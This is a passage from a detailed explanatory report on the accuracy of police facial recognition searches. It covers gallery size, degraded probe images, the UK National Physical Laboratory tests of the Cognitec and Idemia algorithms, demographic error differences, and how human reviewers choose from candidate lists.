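A larger gallery produces more false positives, but it may also contain more of the culprits. In the invented example with a fifth of the culprits enrolled, doubling the gallery would raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 10% if the comparisons were independent. If the added people included none of the culprits, and the other rates stayed the same, the share of first candidates who are right would fall from 73% to 59%. If the larger gallery instead raised the share of culprits enrolled to 30%, about 71% of first candidates would be right. The force would then get 180 correct first candidates instead of 120,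 but also about 74 wrong ones instead of 44. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well later checks catch the wrong ones.

### Can rank-one accuracy collapse in a very large gallery?

Rank-one accuracy also falls as a gallery grows, but researchers disagree about how much this matters. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, offer a way to forecast the fall from small tests. Their model is based on groups of people whom a technique cannot tell apart. Each person in a group of four has a one in four chance of being correctly identified, and adding people to the gallery makes such groups larger. The model describes the groups with two numbers, one for how much information the technique has about people and one for how unevenly people fall into groups.

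A technique that identifies 99% of people correctly in a gallery of 100, and 80% in a gallery of 1,000, would identify only about 21% in a gallery of 10,000, according to the model. Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 476 accuracy curves for many kinds of identification, including faces, location records and writing style. Their forecasts for galleries ten times larger were typically off by about five percentage points.

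Canmetin and colleagues apply this concern to police use. They point out that NIST's largest mugshot gallery has 12 million people, while some systems search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet, and that accuracy could fall much further at that scale.

This worry is weaker for good mugshots. NIST found that the miss rates of some of the more accurate algorithms rise roughly in proportion to the gallery size to the power of 0.06. If that pattern continued from 12 million people to 300 million, NEC-2's rank-one miss rate would rise from 0.31% to about 0.38%. Nobody has shown that it does, and miss rates for poor pictures could rise more like the steep forecasts. The model of Rocher and colleagues covers only searches for people who are in the gallery, so its forecast of rank-one accuracy still has to be multiplied by the enrolled share.

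### Using a candidate's other photographs

Software could avoid much of this trouble if it could tell when the person in the probe is missing from the gallery. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, try to detect this from the ranks of the first candidate's other photographs. If the first candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top. A stranger may rank first because one picture has a similar expression, beard or lighting to the probe, but their other pictures should then rank much lower.

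The researchers took people with at least five photographs each and used the newest as the probe. They searched for each person twice, once with four of the person's other photographs in the gallery and once without them. After each search, they recorded the ranks of the first candidate's three other photographs. They then trained a small neural network to predict from those ranks whether the person in the probe was in the gallery, and tested it on the 20% of the data they had held back.

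Most of the data came from MORPH, a collection of photographs often used to study ageing faces. The probes showed about 9,000 people from MORPH, divided into four groups by race and sex, and each search used a gallery from a single group. The researchers also blurred the probes, shrank them from 224 pixels wide to 28, or simulated the distortion caused by turbulent air. The table gives the share of correct judgments for African-American men with AdaFace, a recent face recognition model.

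| Method | Clear | Blurred | Shrunk | Turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of other photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% | 93.3% | 97.5% |
| Threshold on the highest score | 71.4% | 72.5% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| CAFace, which combines a person's photographs | 87.1% | 92.8% | 93.5% | 92.0% |

The gap between the first two rows probably exaggerates the advantage over thresholds. The researchers set the threshold to allow one false positive in 10,000 searches. That would reject many correct matches, so a looser threshold might have done better. CAFace was also slightly more accurate on the shrunk pictures. The new method with AdaFace was about 95% accurate on a second collection when people in the probes wore sunglasses. The method did no better than a coin toss on shrunk pictures when it used FaceNet, an older model.

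These percentages come from tests in which exactly half of the searches were for people who were enrolled. If only a fifth of the people searched for are enrolled, and the method wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects candidates at the same rate, about 92% of the first candidates it accepts would be right with clear pictures, and about 78% with shrunk ones. Bhatta and colleagues say that their method doesn't depend on how often people are enrolled. That is true of how the network judges a candidate, but the chance that an accepted candidate is the right person still depends on the enrolled share.

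The method also doesn't work for a candidate with only one photograph. In a gallery of 1.6 million people that Grother and colleagues describe, 80.1% had one photograph, and about 2.5% had the four used in the main experiments. Bhatta and colleagues propose training separate networks for candidates with fewer photographs, but the method always needs at least one extra photograph. It would probably also fail if the candidate were the identical twin of the person in the probe, since all of the twin's photographs would resemble the probe.

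The galleries were also tiny by police standards, with at most about 4,500 people. Among millions of faces, many strangers could rank between two photographs of the right person. The researchers accept that large systems may need a more complex network. They also trained a separate network for each group and each kind of damage to the picture, whereas a real crime-scene image may be blurred, small and badly lit at once.

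## Whether a test result holds for crime-scene images

A published error rate describes one set of photographs, one gallery and one choice of settings. A police force that searches with worse pictures or a much larger gallery will get different error rates. Before relying on a published rate, the force needs to check how closely the test resembled its own searches.

### Comparing a test with a police search

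The force should start with a random sample of the probe images it has searched with, including those that produced no lead, because sampling only successful searches would make its images look better than they are. It can then compare the sample with the test images on each of these conditions.

| Condition | What to compare | Usual effect of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe source | Posed portrait, selfie, phone picture or CCTV frame | CCTV frames often combine several of the problems below |
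| Resolution | Pixels between the eyes | Small faces lower the right person's score |
| Blur | Focus and movement | Blur lowers the right person's score |
| Pose | Angle of the head | A turned head hides part of the face |
| Lighting | Shadow, glare, contrast | Effects vary between algorithms |
| Occlusion | Masks, sunglasses, hats | The algorithm has less of the face to compare |
| Age gap | Years between the probe and the gallery photograph | Long gaps lower the right person's score |
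| Editing | Any change beyond cropping and brightness | Added features can favor a stranger |
| Gallery size | Number of people and photographs | More people means more high-scoring strangers |
| Gallery composition | Age, sex, ethnicity, relatives, picture quality | More people like the culprit means more look-alikes |
| Threshold | The score a candidate must reach | A lower threshold returns more right people and more strangers |
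| List length | Number of candidates shown | A longer list raises top-k accuracy and the reviewer's workload |

If the differences are large, the force could run its own small test, using crime-scene pictures of people it has identified by other means, such as fingerprints. Searching a copy of the gallery that includes these people would give a miss rate, and searching again after removing them would give a false positive rate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited five forces and recommended that police set standards for image quality and check accuracy regularly, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

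The best algorithm for one kind of picture may not be the best for another. Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters* reports that the leading vendor in NIST's latest one-to-one tests varied with the type of photograph. The photographs were mugshots or came from visa applications, border crossings or kiosks, not from CCTV.

### Experiments with damaged photographs

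Blur mainly affects the right person's score. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) searched for people in the MORPH collection, with each person's newest photograph as the probe and the older ones in the gallery. They blurred the probes to five strengths and, separately, shrank them from 224 pixels wide to as little as 28. They ran the searches with three open-source algorithms, ArcFace, AdaFace and MagFace.

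As the images got worse, the right person's score fell toward those of the closest strangers, which hardly changed. With ArcFace, a stranger came first in more than 1% of searches for women at the strongest blur, and in more than 10% when the image was 28 pixels wide, even though the right person was in the gallery every time. MORPH has only about 26,400 people, and each picture had only one kind of damage, so a real search could do worse.

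Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, seem to have found the opposite. Their false positives were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality. They generated 50,000 artificial faces with StyleGAN3 and, for each run, drew 167 gallery images and 167 probes. The gallery included the faces in 83 of the probes but not the other 84. They varied contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution one at a time, searched with ArcFace, and repeated the experiment 256 times.

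The two results differ because Cuellar and colleagues used a threshold and Bhatta and colleagues did not. Damage to a picture can lower the scores of both strangers and the right person, so fewer of either reach a fixed threshold and the search tends to return nobody. Without a threshold, the first candidate is more likely to be a stranger when the probe is blurred. Most American police searches have no threshold, so ranking a stranger first is the more relevant error for them.

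In Cuellar and colleagues' experiment, misses rose as the images got worse, most of all with blur and low resolution. False positives generally fell, although low contrast and excessive brightness could each produce many of them. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. The gallery held only 167 faces, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to a search of millions.

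The paper also concludes that even with poor images, facial recognition is substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. It compares a false positive rate of 0.0001% for facial recognition with 0.1% for fingerprints and 1.01% for firearms. But the facial recognition figure comes from one-to-one comparisons of good photographs, so it doesn't support the claim about poor images.

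A third experiment, in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (Norman, Agarwal and Farid, 2023), made the other faces harder to tell apart. It compared a probe with six portraits, one of the same person and five of the people in the collection whom the algorithm under test judged most similar. The algorithm succeeded if it gave the right person the highest score. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

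| Photographs | FaceNet | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Artificial faces | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| Artificial faces with glasses or masks, turned heads and low light | 63.1% | 88.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, accuracies above 95% fell to as low as 65%. Poor image quality explains only part of that drop. The earlier figures of 95% to 99% came from different tests, and FaceNet scored only 73.1% on undegraded images of real faces. Its accuracy on artificial faces rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when the researchers replaced the five look-alikes with less similar people. Using look-alikes does make the test more realistic, because the right person in a police search also competes with the most similar strangers in the gallery. But the test is still easier than police work in one way, because the right person is always among the six candidates.

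Police mainly use other algorithms. British forces search the national database with software from the German company Cognitec, and Cuellar and colleagues name Clearview AI, Amazon Rekognition and Oosto among the tools American police use. FaceNet (2015) and ArcFace (2019) work in broadly the same way as commercial algorithms, so blur and low resolution probably harm commercial algorithms too. But the percentages can't be applied to them, because ArcFace's results show that a newer algorithm can lose much less accuracy under the same conditions.

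### Edited probes

An edited probe image is harder to assess than a blurred one because editing can add facial features that the person in the original doesn't have. The edited image is sharp, so a candidate who resembles the added features may get a high score, and a reviewer who compares the candidate with that image will see the same false resemblance.

In 2017, New York detectives got no useful match from a pixelated picture of a man suspected of stealing beer. One of them thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with photographs of Harrelson and picked a candidate from the results. NIST's rank-one accuracy for good portraits might have described how well the software could find Harrelson, but it didn't measure the chance of finding the suspect with photographs of someone else.

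Police sketches have a similar problem, because they depend on what a witness remembers and how an artist draws it. When researchers searched 10,000 photographs with sketches in 2013, an older Cognitec algorithm put the right person among the first 200 candidates in only 4% to 7% of searches.

A reviewer can partly check an edit by searching with both the original and edited images and comparing the candidate lists. If a candidate ranks high only in the search with the edited image, the edit may have created the resemblance. The reviewer should then compare the candidate with the original image. If the original shows too little of the face for that comparison, the edited image can't supply the missing evidence.

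### The test of the British national system

The most useful public test of software that police use is the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5, which the government published in December 2025. The laboratory photographed 401 people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. It put one posed portrait of each in a gallery with about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women.

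The probes were posed portraits, selfies, phone pictures and ordinary camera photographs. Some had uneven lighting, and people could wear sunglasses or sunhats. But the eyes were about 200 pixels apart, and the photographers took another picture if a phone image was blurred or the person's eyes were closed. By comparison, the smallest images in Bhatta and colleagues' experiment were 28 pixels across in total.

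The laboratory ran 3,513 mated searches, meaning searches for people whose portraits were in the gallery. Each returned up to 200 candidates. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 searches, or 99.91%. The right person came second in two of the other three, and the software couldn't process the picture in the third. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people after removing their portraits from the gallery.

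| Threshold | Mated searches that returned the right person | Non-mated searches that returned a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

The Home Office's *Summary* states that the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of mated searches at the setting police use. It doesn't give that setting or its false positive rate. In the table, only thresholds of 0.80 and below reach about 99%, so the police setting probably produced a false positive rate of at least a few percent in this test.

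That rate could be much higher in practice, because the national database has about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as the test gallery. Under the formula for independent comparisons, which is only a rough guide, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become roughly 20%. The near-zero rate in the test at a threshold of 0.85 therefore might not hold for a gallery of that size.

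The laboratory intervened manually in 28 searches with odd results, for example by marking the position of the eyes. In some of these, a small face in the background had caused the error. Police also submit pictures with more than one face. UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, summarizing a Guardian report, says inspectors found that blurred photographs and frames with several faces had made results less reliable. An operator who notices the problem can mark the eyes, as the laboratory did.

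### Differences by ethnicity and sex

At rank one without a threshold, the Cognitec algorithm was almost equally accurate for every group because it made only three errors in all. With a threshold, its accuracy differed widely between groups. The second column of the table below shows how often a mated search put the right person among the first two candidates with a score of at least 0.90. The other columns show how often a non-mated search returned a stranger.

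| Person in the probe | Found at 0.90 | Stranger returned at 0.80 | Stranger returned at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the gallery was almost 100 times as likely to return a stranger as one for a white woman who wasn't in it. At 0.70, it was about five times as likely, although searches for both groups returned strangers far more often. The ratio at 0.80 is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women and produced almost no false positives for white women. The difference between Black women and Black men was statistically significant, but the difference between Asian women and Asian men was not.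 At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

Rank-one accuracy can hide these differences. Suppose Anna and Beth each score 0.95 against their own gallery photographs, and the closest stranger scores 0.60 for Anna and 0.78 for Beth. Both women rank first because they outscore the strangers. If their photographs are missing from the gallery and the threshold is 0.75, a search for Anna returns nobody and a search for Beth returns a stranger. The false positive rate depends on whether the closest stranger reaches the threshold, which rank-one accuracy doesn't measure.

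If blur lowers both women's correct scores to 0.75 but does not change the strangers' scores, Anna still ranks first but Beth falls behind a stranger. Equal rank-one accuracy on sharp photographs therefore does not guarantee equal accuracy on blurred ones. In Bhatta and colleagues' experiment, low resolution produced many more wrong first candidates for women than for men.

Which group has the lowest error rate can also depend on the measure. Bhatta and colleagues subtracted the average score of the closest strangers from the average score of the right people, then divided by the typical spread of the scores. A larger result suggests fewer wrong first candidates. With ArcFace, the result was 9.98 for African-American men, 8.50 for white men, 7.28 for white women and 6.93 for African-American women. But when they compared faces one-to-one with a single threshold, white men had the lowest false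 match rate. The rank-one differences between groups narrowed somewhat when each group had the same number of people and photographs, though men still did better than women.

Without a threshold, the software never returns an empty list, so the false positive rate is 100% for every group. A threshold reveals differences between groups and can leave the remaining false positives less evenly spread among them, but it reduces the number of false positives for every group.

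People in the gallery bear most of the risk from a false positive, because police may investigate them for something they didn't do. The National Physical Laboratory calculated who would appear as the first candidate, at a threshold of 0.70, if the demographic mix of non-mated searches (searches for people who aren't in the gallery) matched police arrest figures from 2020 to 2022. White men made up about 69% of the arrests but 29% of the wrong first candidates. Asian men made up about 7% of the arrests and 27% of the wrong first candidates. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong first candidates.

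Some of this imbalance comes from the test gallery, which held as many Black women as white men. If the national database followed the arrest figures, it would have about 13 million images of white men, over 400 times as many as in the test, and about 190,000 of Black women, roughly six times as many. White men would then have far more look-alikes than they had in the test, so the real gap could be smaller. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears on the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

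### The replacement algorithm

The government has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test with the same photographs. The right person came first in all 3,513 mated searches, with scores from 3,981 to 18,922. The closest strangers in non-mated searches scored between 1,077 and 3,051. With a threshold of 3,500, between these ranges, the searches returned every right person and no strangers, so there were no differences between groups.

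Differences reappeared at thresholds outside the gap. At 2,010, non-mated searches returned a stranger for 9.1% of Black women's pictures and 3.2% of white women's, although the differences by ethnicity and sex weren't statistically significant. At 7,727, the algorithm found 90.2% of Black women and 98.3% of Asian men, and the differences by ethnicity were significant.

This result is much better than Cognitec's, and the gap between the scores leaves some room for worse pictures. How much is unclear, because poor probes would lower the scores of the right people and a gallery of 19 million would contain strangers with higher scores. There were no errors in 3,914 non-mated searches, but the pictures came from only 401 people, so a true error rate of several in a thousand could plausibly have produced the same result.

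The laboratory left one pair of identical twins out of its analysis of non-mated searches. Neither algorithm confused the twins when both were in the gallery. But each twin scored as high against the other as a correct match normally does, so a threshold would probably not tell them apart.

### What changed after the test

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the Cognitec results in September 2024, over a year before the government published them. The National Police Chiefs' Council briefly raised the threshold, then reversed the change after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters what the threshold was after that. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025),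 deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier.

The Home Office's response relied mainly on reviewers and a new algorithm. Its *Summary* says police reissued training and guidance to remind operators of the existing checks, and operational tests of the Idemia algorithm would start in early 2026. The Home Office also asked HMICFRS to inspect how forces used the technology.

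The replacement has taken longer than expected. In December 2025, Wilding and Boffey reported that it should be in operation in 2026. In November 2026, the government planned to make it available to police the following year, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government also plans a law that would require police to show independent evidence that their software doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race. The campaign group Big Brother Watch has criticized the police for continuing to use the Cognitec algorithm at settings they know to be biased.

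### Why a return rate is not an accuracy rate

Police often have no error rates for their own searches, but they may know how many searches return a potential match. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that of the 4,006 searches Police Scotland ran in 2023–24, only 2%, or about 80, did so. The figure comes from a review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and the Scottish police inspectorate, who concluded that the technology may have little value in most cases.

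A return rate of 2% doesn't measure how often the software was right. Some of the 80 or so potential matches may be wrong, and an empty result is correct for anyone who isn't in the database. Poor pictures may explain some of the other empty results. The reviewers found that a sizeable portion of Scottish custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for facial recognition, so some of the poor pictures were in the database itself.

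Lowering the threshold can raise the return rate while making the results less reliable. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches, 200 of them for people in the gallery, with the same error rates as Cognitec in the laboratory's test. At a threshold of 0.90, about 184 searches return the right person and none return only strangers. At 0.70, about 200 return the right person and 261 return only strangers. The return rate rises from 18% to 46%, but only 16 of the additional results are correct.

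Raising the threshold in actual British police searches had a similar effect on the return rate. Police documents seen by Wilding and Boffey show that the share of searches with potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. With blurred pictures, more of the right people have low scores, so a strict threshold would remove more of them than it did in the laboratory. The figures don't show how many of the potential matches that were lost were wrong. To find out, the police would have had to follow up a sample of them.

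The 56% and Police Scotland's 2% both describe searches of the national database, but they probably measure different things. The 56% may include every search in which the software returned a candidate, while the 2% may include only those in which an operator accepted a candidate. Differences in picture quality and in the share of culprits already in the database could also explain part of the gap. Return rates are a poor way to compare forces unless the forces define them the same way.

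### Do better algorithms solve the problem?

These worries may be out of date. Researchers who study public attitudes to the technology write in The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* that the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's test miss fewer than 1% of people at a false positive rate of 0.3%. They also write that the systems now used in Britain and the United States are no longer less accurate for people who aren't white. Idemia's results support their optimism about new software, as does the experiment by Norman and colleagues, in which ArcFace coped with turned heads, masks and poor light much better than the older FaceNet.

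Their claim about ethnicity is too strong for Britain, however, because police there were still using Cognitec, whose false positives differed widely between groups. They also cite the laboratory's figure of 99%, which applies to mostly good pictures of people who were in the gallery. There is convincing evidence that leading algorithms tolerate some blur, age or an awkward pose. It is much less certain how well they cope with the pictures a particular police force submits, because none of these tests used a representative sample of real probes.

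Even a test with such a sample would cover only the software. The National Physical Laboratory says it did not assess whether operators correct the algorithm's bias, although the Home Office relies on them to do so. Officers also choose and sometimes edit the probe, and an investigator decides what to do with the result. An independent test of the whole process would give officers pictures of people whose identities the testers know, including some people who aren't in the gallery. The testers would then count how often the final report names the right person, the wrong person or nobody.

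Routine police records are a weak substitute. British forces make more than 300,000 search requests a year, but Biometric Update's account of the inspection says they generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance. Forces must audit 1% of their search records. According to figures reported by LBC, two forces had audited the required number, ten had audited more, seven had no auditor, and 22 had submitted incomplete information or none. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from a search of the national database, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

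## How people choose from a candidate list

A reviewer can lose a lead by rejecting a list that contains the right person, or send the police after an innocent person by choosing the wrong candidate. Published tests of algorithms don't measure either mistake. Psychologists measure them by showing people candidate lists, or single pairs of photographs, for which the psychologists already know the correct answers.

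People make both mistakes often, even with good photographs. It is less clear how much a candidate's rank or similarity score adds to these mistakes. The evidence on rank comes mainly from fingerprint studies, and most experiments on machine advice use pairs of faces instead of lists.

### Lists of eight faces

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built candidate lists from Australian passport photographs using software from Cognitec, whose algorithm searches the British national database. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport pictures and returned the eight strangers it scored as most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with an older photograph of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces so that position did not reveal the score. Participants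 had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't in the list.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They gave the right answer for 45.1% of lists when the applicant was in their forties, 41.1% when the applicant was an adolescent or young adult, and 39.0% when the applicant was a child. Carragher and Hancock (2022) report in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* that, for adult faces, the students found the right person in 44% of the lists that included them. They correctly rejected about 45% of the lists that didn't, and chose a stranger from the other 55%.

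Ageing made the task harder, since the two photographs of each adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. But these were passport photographs, which must meet strict quality rules, and the researchers left out applicants who wore glasses or had their mouths open. A frame from a shop camera would usually show much less of the face.

The second experiment compared untrained people with two groups of passport staff. Review staff check candidate lists as one of many tasks and have little training in comparing faces. Facial examiners are specialists who investigate suspected fraud, and some of them give evidence in court. Everyone judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

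| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who rejected every list would have scored 50%, slightly more than the review staff, but would never have found anyone. The review staff checked about 60 candidate lists on an average working day, but this practice doesn't seem to have improved their accuracy, perhaps because reviewers rarely learn whether their decisions were right. Years of service had no clear relationship with accuracy in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

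The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong person less often. When the right person was not on the list, they correctly said so about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups. When the right person was on the list, they chose that person about 18 points more often, but were just as likely as the other groups to say the person wasn't there. This skill would be valuable in police work because it protects innocent people without losing more leads.

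The size of the examiners' advantage is uncertain because the study tested only seven of them. White and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the advantage came from training, feedback from coworkers or natural ability. The time limit may have held the examiners back, since other research has found that examiners' expertise shows most when they can look at faces for longer.

### Combining the reviewer's errors with the software's

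White and colleagues suggest halving an algorithm's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the software and the reviewer together. This is only a rough rule, because it mixes lists that include the right person with lists that don't. Separate results for the two kinds of list are more informative.

If the right person is in the gallery, the software has to put them on the list and the reviewer has to pick them out:

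chance of finding an enrolled person = top-k accuracy × share of lists containing that person from which the reviewer chooses them.

The Cognitec algorithm put the right person among the first eight candidates in about 90% of mated searches of 1.6 million mugshots. If reviewers then picked the right person 44% of the time, as the students did with adult faces, they would find about 40% (90% × 44%) of the people who were enrolled.

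The reviewer will also choose strangers from lists that don't include the right person, and the number of such lists depends on what share of the people searched for are enrolled in the database. The table applies the experiment's error rates to 1,000 searches. For the examiners, it assumes that their accuracy was 69% whether or not the list included the right person.

| Reviewer | Enrolled share | Right person chosen | Stranger chosen when the right person isn't listed | Choices that are right, at most |
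|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 50% | 198 | 303 | 40% |
| Student | 20% | 79 | 451 | 15% |
| Examiner | 50% | 311 | 171 | 65% |
| Examiner | 20% | 124 | 254 | 33% |

The last column is an upper limit because the table leaves out strangers chosen from lists that did include the right person. Even for the examiners, at least two-thirds of the choices would be wrong if a fifth of the people searched for were enrolled. These figures don't predict any police force's error rate. A police reviewer may have hours instead of 18 seconds and may be able to send a doubtful case to a colleague, but the probe image will often be of lower quality than a passport photograph. The table does show that a reviewer who is right about most lists can still be wrong about most of the people they choose.

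The calculation also assumes that reviewers are just as willing to choose someone when the right person is rarely on the list as when they often are. The right person was on the list half the time in the experiment, but very rarely is in passport checks, because by one estimate only one application in 400 is fraudulent.

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 78 people judge, with advice from software, whether two photographs showed the same person. In one block of trials, half of the pairs showed different people, and in the others only 10% or 5% did. The share of correct answers did not differ significantly between blocks, but people were more inclined to answer "same" when most pairs showed the same person. If reviewers of candidate lists adapt in the same way, those who rarely see the right person would choose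 fewer strangers than the table suggests, but they would also miss more culprits.

### Longer lists

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, but it also gives the reviewer more chances to err. Carragher and Hancock report that, in a study by Heyer and colleagues (2018), both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the list grew. This is some of the most relevant evidence for police work because the study used lists of faces and included professionals.

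A longer list helps find culprits only if top-k accuracy rises by a larger proportion than the reviewers' success rate falls. Suppose top-ten accuracy is 95% and top-fifty accuracy is 97%. If reviewers find the right person in 70% of the ten-face lists that include them, they find 66.5% of enrolled culprits. If the longer list lowers their success rate to 65%, they find only about 63%, even though the software lists the right person more often. Each longer list also shows reviewers forty more innocent people.

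With good mugshots, a tiny loss of accuracy by the reviewer can outweigh the benefit of a longer candidate list. In NIST's 2019 test, showing fifty candidates instead of one raised Microsoft-5's accuracy only from 99.48% to 99.79%. If the extra faces lowered a reviewer's success rate from 70% to 69.7%, that would more than cancel the improvement. A longer list makes more sense for poor pictures, because the software is more likely to rank the right person tenth or thirtieth. But reviewers also find poor pictures harder to compare, so a police force would have to test its reviewers as well as its software to find the best length.

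### Closer lookalikes

The strangers on a candidate list are harder to reject than strangers chosen at random, because the software selects them for resembling the probe. White and colleagues argue that this partly explains their participants' high error rates. They compare their results with an earlier experiment by Bruce and colleagues, in which people looked for a face among ten others and made errors on about 30% of lists, although the photographs were taken only minutes apart.

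People chose strangers from more than half of the lists that didn't include the right person. The ten-year gap between passport photographs could explain why they often failed to recognize the right person, but not why they chose strangers. White and colleagues conclude that the strangers were probably more confusing than the faces in the earlier experiment. Software had picked the strangers from over a million pictures, whereas people had picked the earlier faces from a much smaller collection. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the photographs and the participants.

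In the second experiment, people judged 52.3% of lists correctly when the applicant wasn't white and 48.1% when the applicant was white. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that people make more mistakes with faces of another ethnicity. The supply of lookalikes may also explain this result. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more potential lookalikes to choose from when the applicant was white. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and aren't certain of the explanation.

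An algorithm that is better at judging resemblance might make a reviewer's job harder when the right person isn't in the gallery, because it could fill the list with strangers who look more like the person being searched for. White and colleagues used only one algorithm, so their experiment doesn't test this.

The effect may also be small, because the faces that software scores as similar don't always look similar to people. Carragher and Hancock compared a modern algorithm's scores with the judgments of 383 people on the same pairs of photographs. When both photographs showed the same person, the correlation between the algorithm's score and human accuracy was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they showed different people, the correlation was −0.27, which means that people tended to do worse on pairs the software scored as more alike, but the relationship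 was weak. Some pairs that were difficult for the software were judged correctly by more than 90% of people.

Better software would still help reviewers when the person searched for is enrolled, because it would leave that person off the list less often. But if few of the people searched for are enrolled, most lists contain only strangers, and it matters more how closely those strangers resemble the person searched for.

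### The effect of being first on the list

The main evidence that people favor the first candidate comes from fingerprints. Police search fingerprint databases much as they search face databases. The software returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. Dror and colleagues (2012) ran such searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites the experiment as a reason to expect similar errors with faces.

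Because the order was random, a print's position had no bearing on whether it matched, and any preference for the top print was a mistake. On a real candidate list, it is sensible for a reviewer to look hardest at the first face, because that face is more likely than the others to be the right one. In the earlier example with 80% rank-one accuracy and half of the people enrolled, the first candidate was right in 40% of searches, and one of the other nine was right in 7.5%.

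If a reviewer accepts a doubtful face partly because it ranked first, the reviewer's decision is no longer an independent check. The investigator then hears that the software found the person and a trained reviewer agreed, which sounds like two pieces of evidence even though the software's ranking influenced both.

The effect may not be equally strong with faces, because fingerprint examiners and facial reviewers have different training and compare different things. White and colleagues' study can't settle the question, because they shuffled their lists and never suggested to participants that the order meant anything.

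### Scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether information displayed beside a face affects how people judge it. They recruited 156 American adults online, presumably untrained in comparing faces, and excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose. In each of two tasks, the remaining 149 compared a surveillance picture of a real criminal suspect with three candidates that facial recognition had supposedly found. The candidates were actually lookalikes the researchers had found through Google image searches, so the correct answer was always "none of them".

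In one task, the candidates came with "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, one candidate was described as having committed similar crimes, another as already being in prison when the crime happened, and the third as having served in the Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the scores and backgrounds at random. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the suspect, from 1 to 7, and then chose one candidate or none.

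| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces looked to people, but not whom they chose. People chose each candidate about a third of the time, as expected if the scores had no effect on their choices. The experiment is therefore not evidence that a high score causes people to choose the wrong person.

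The result doesn't rule out an effect of the scores on people's choices. Only 110 people chose anyone in this task, so the true share choosing the candidate with a score of 98 could plausibly be from about 26% to 43%. The three scores were also fairly close together and all looked high, and people might react more strongly if they saw 98 beside one face and 40 beside another.

The first candidate always had the highest score and the third the lowest, so any effect of the scores on the ratings might partly be an effect of position. For the same reason, the experiment is a limited test of how rank affects judgments of faces. People rated a candidate as more similar when it was first and had the highest score, but they did not choose it noticeably more often.

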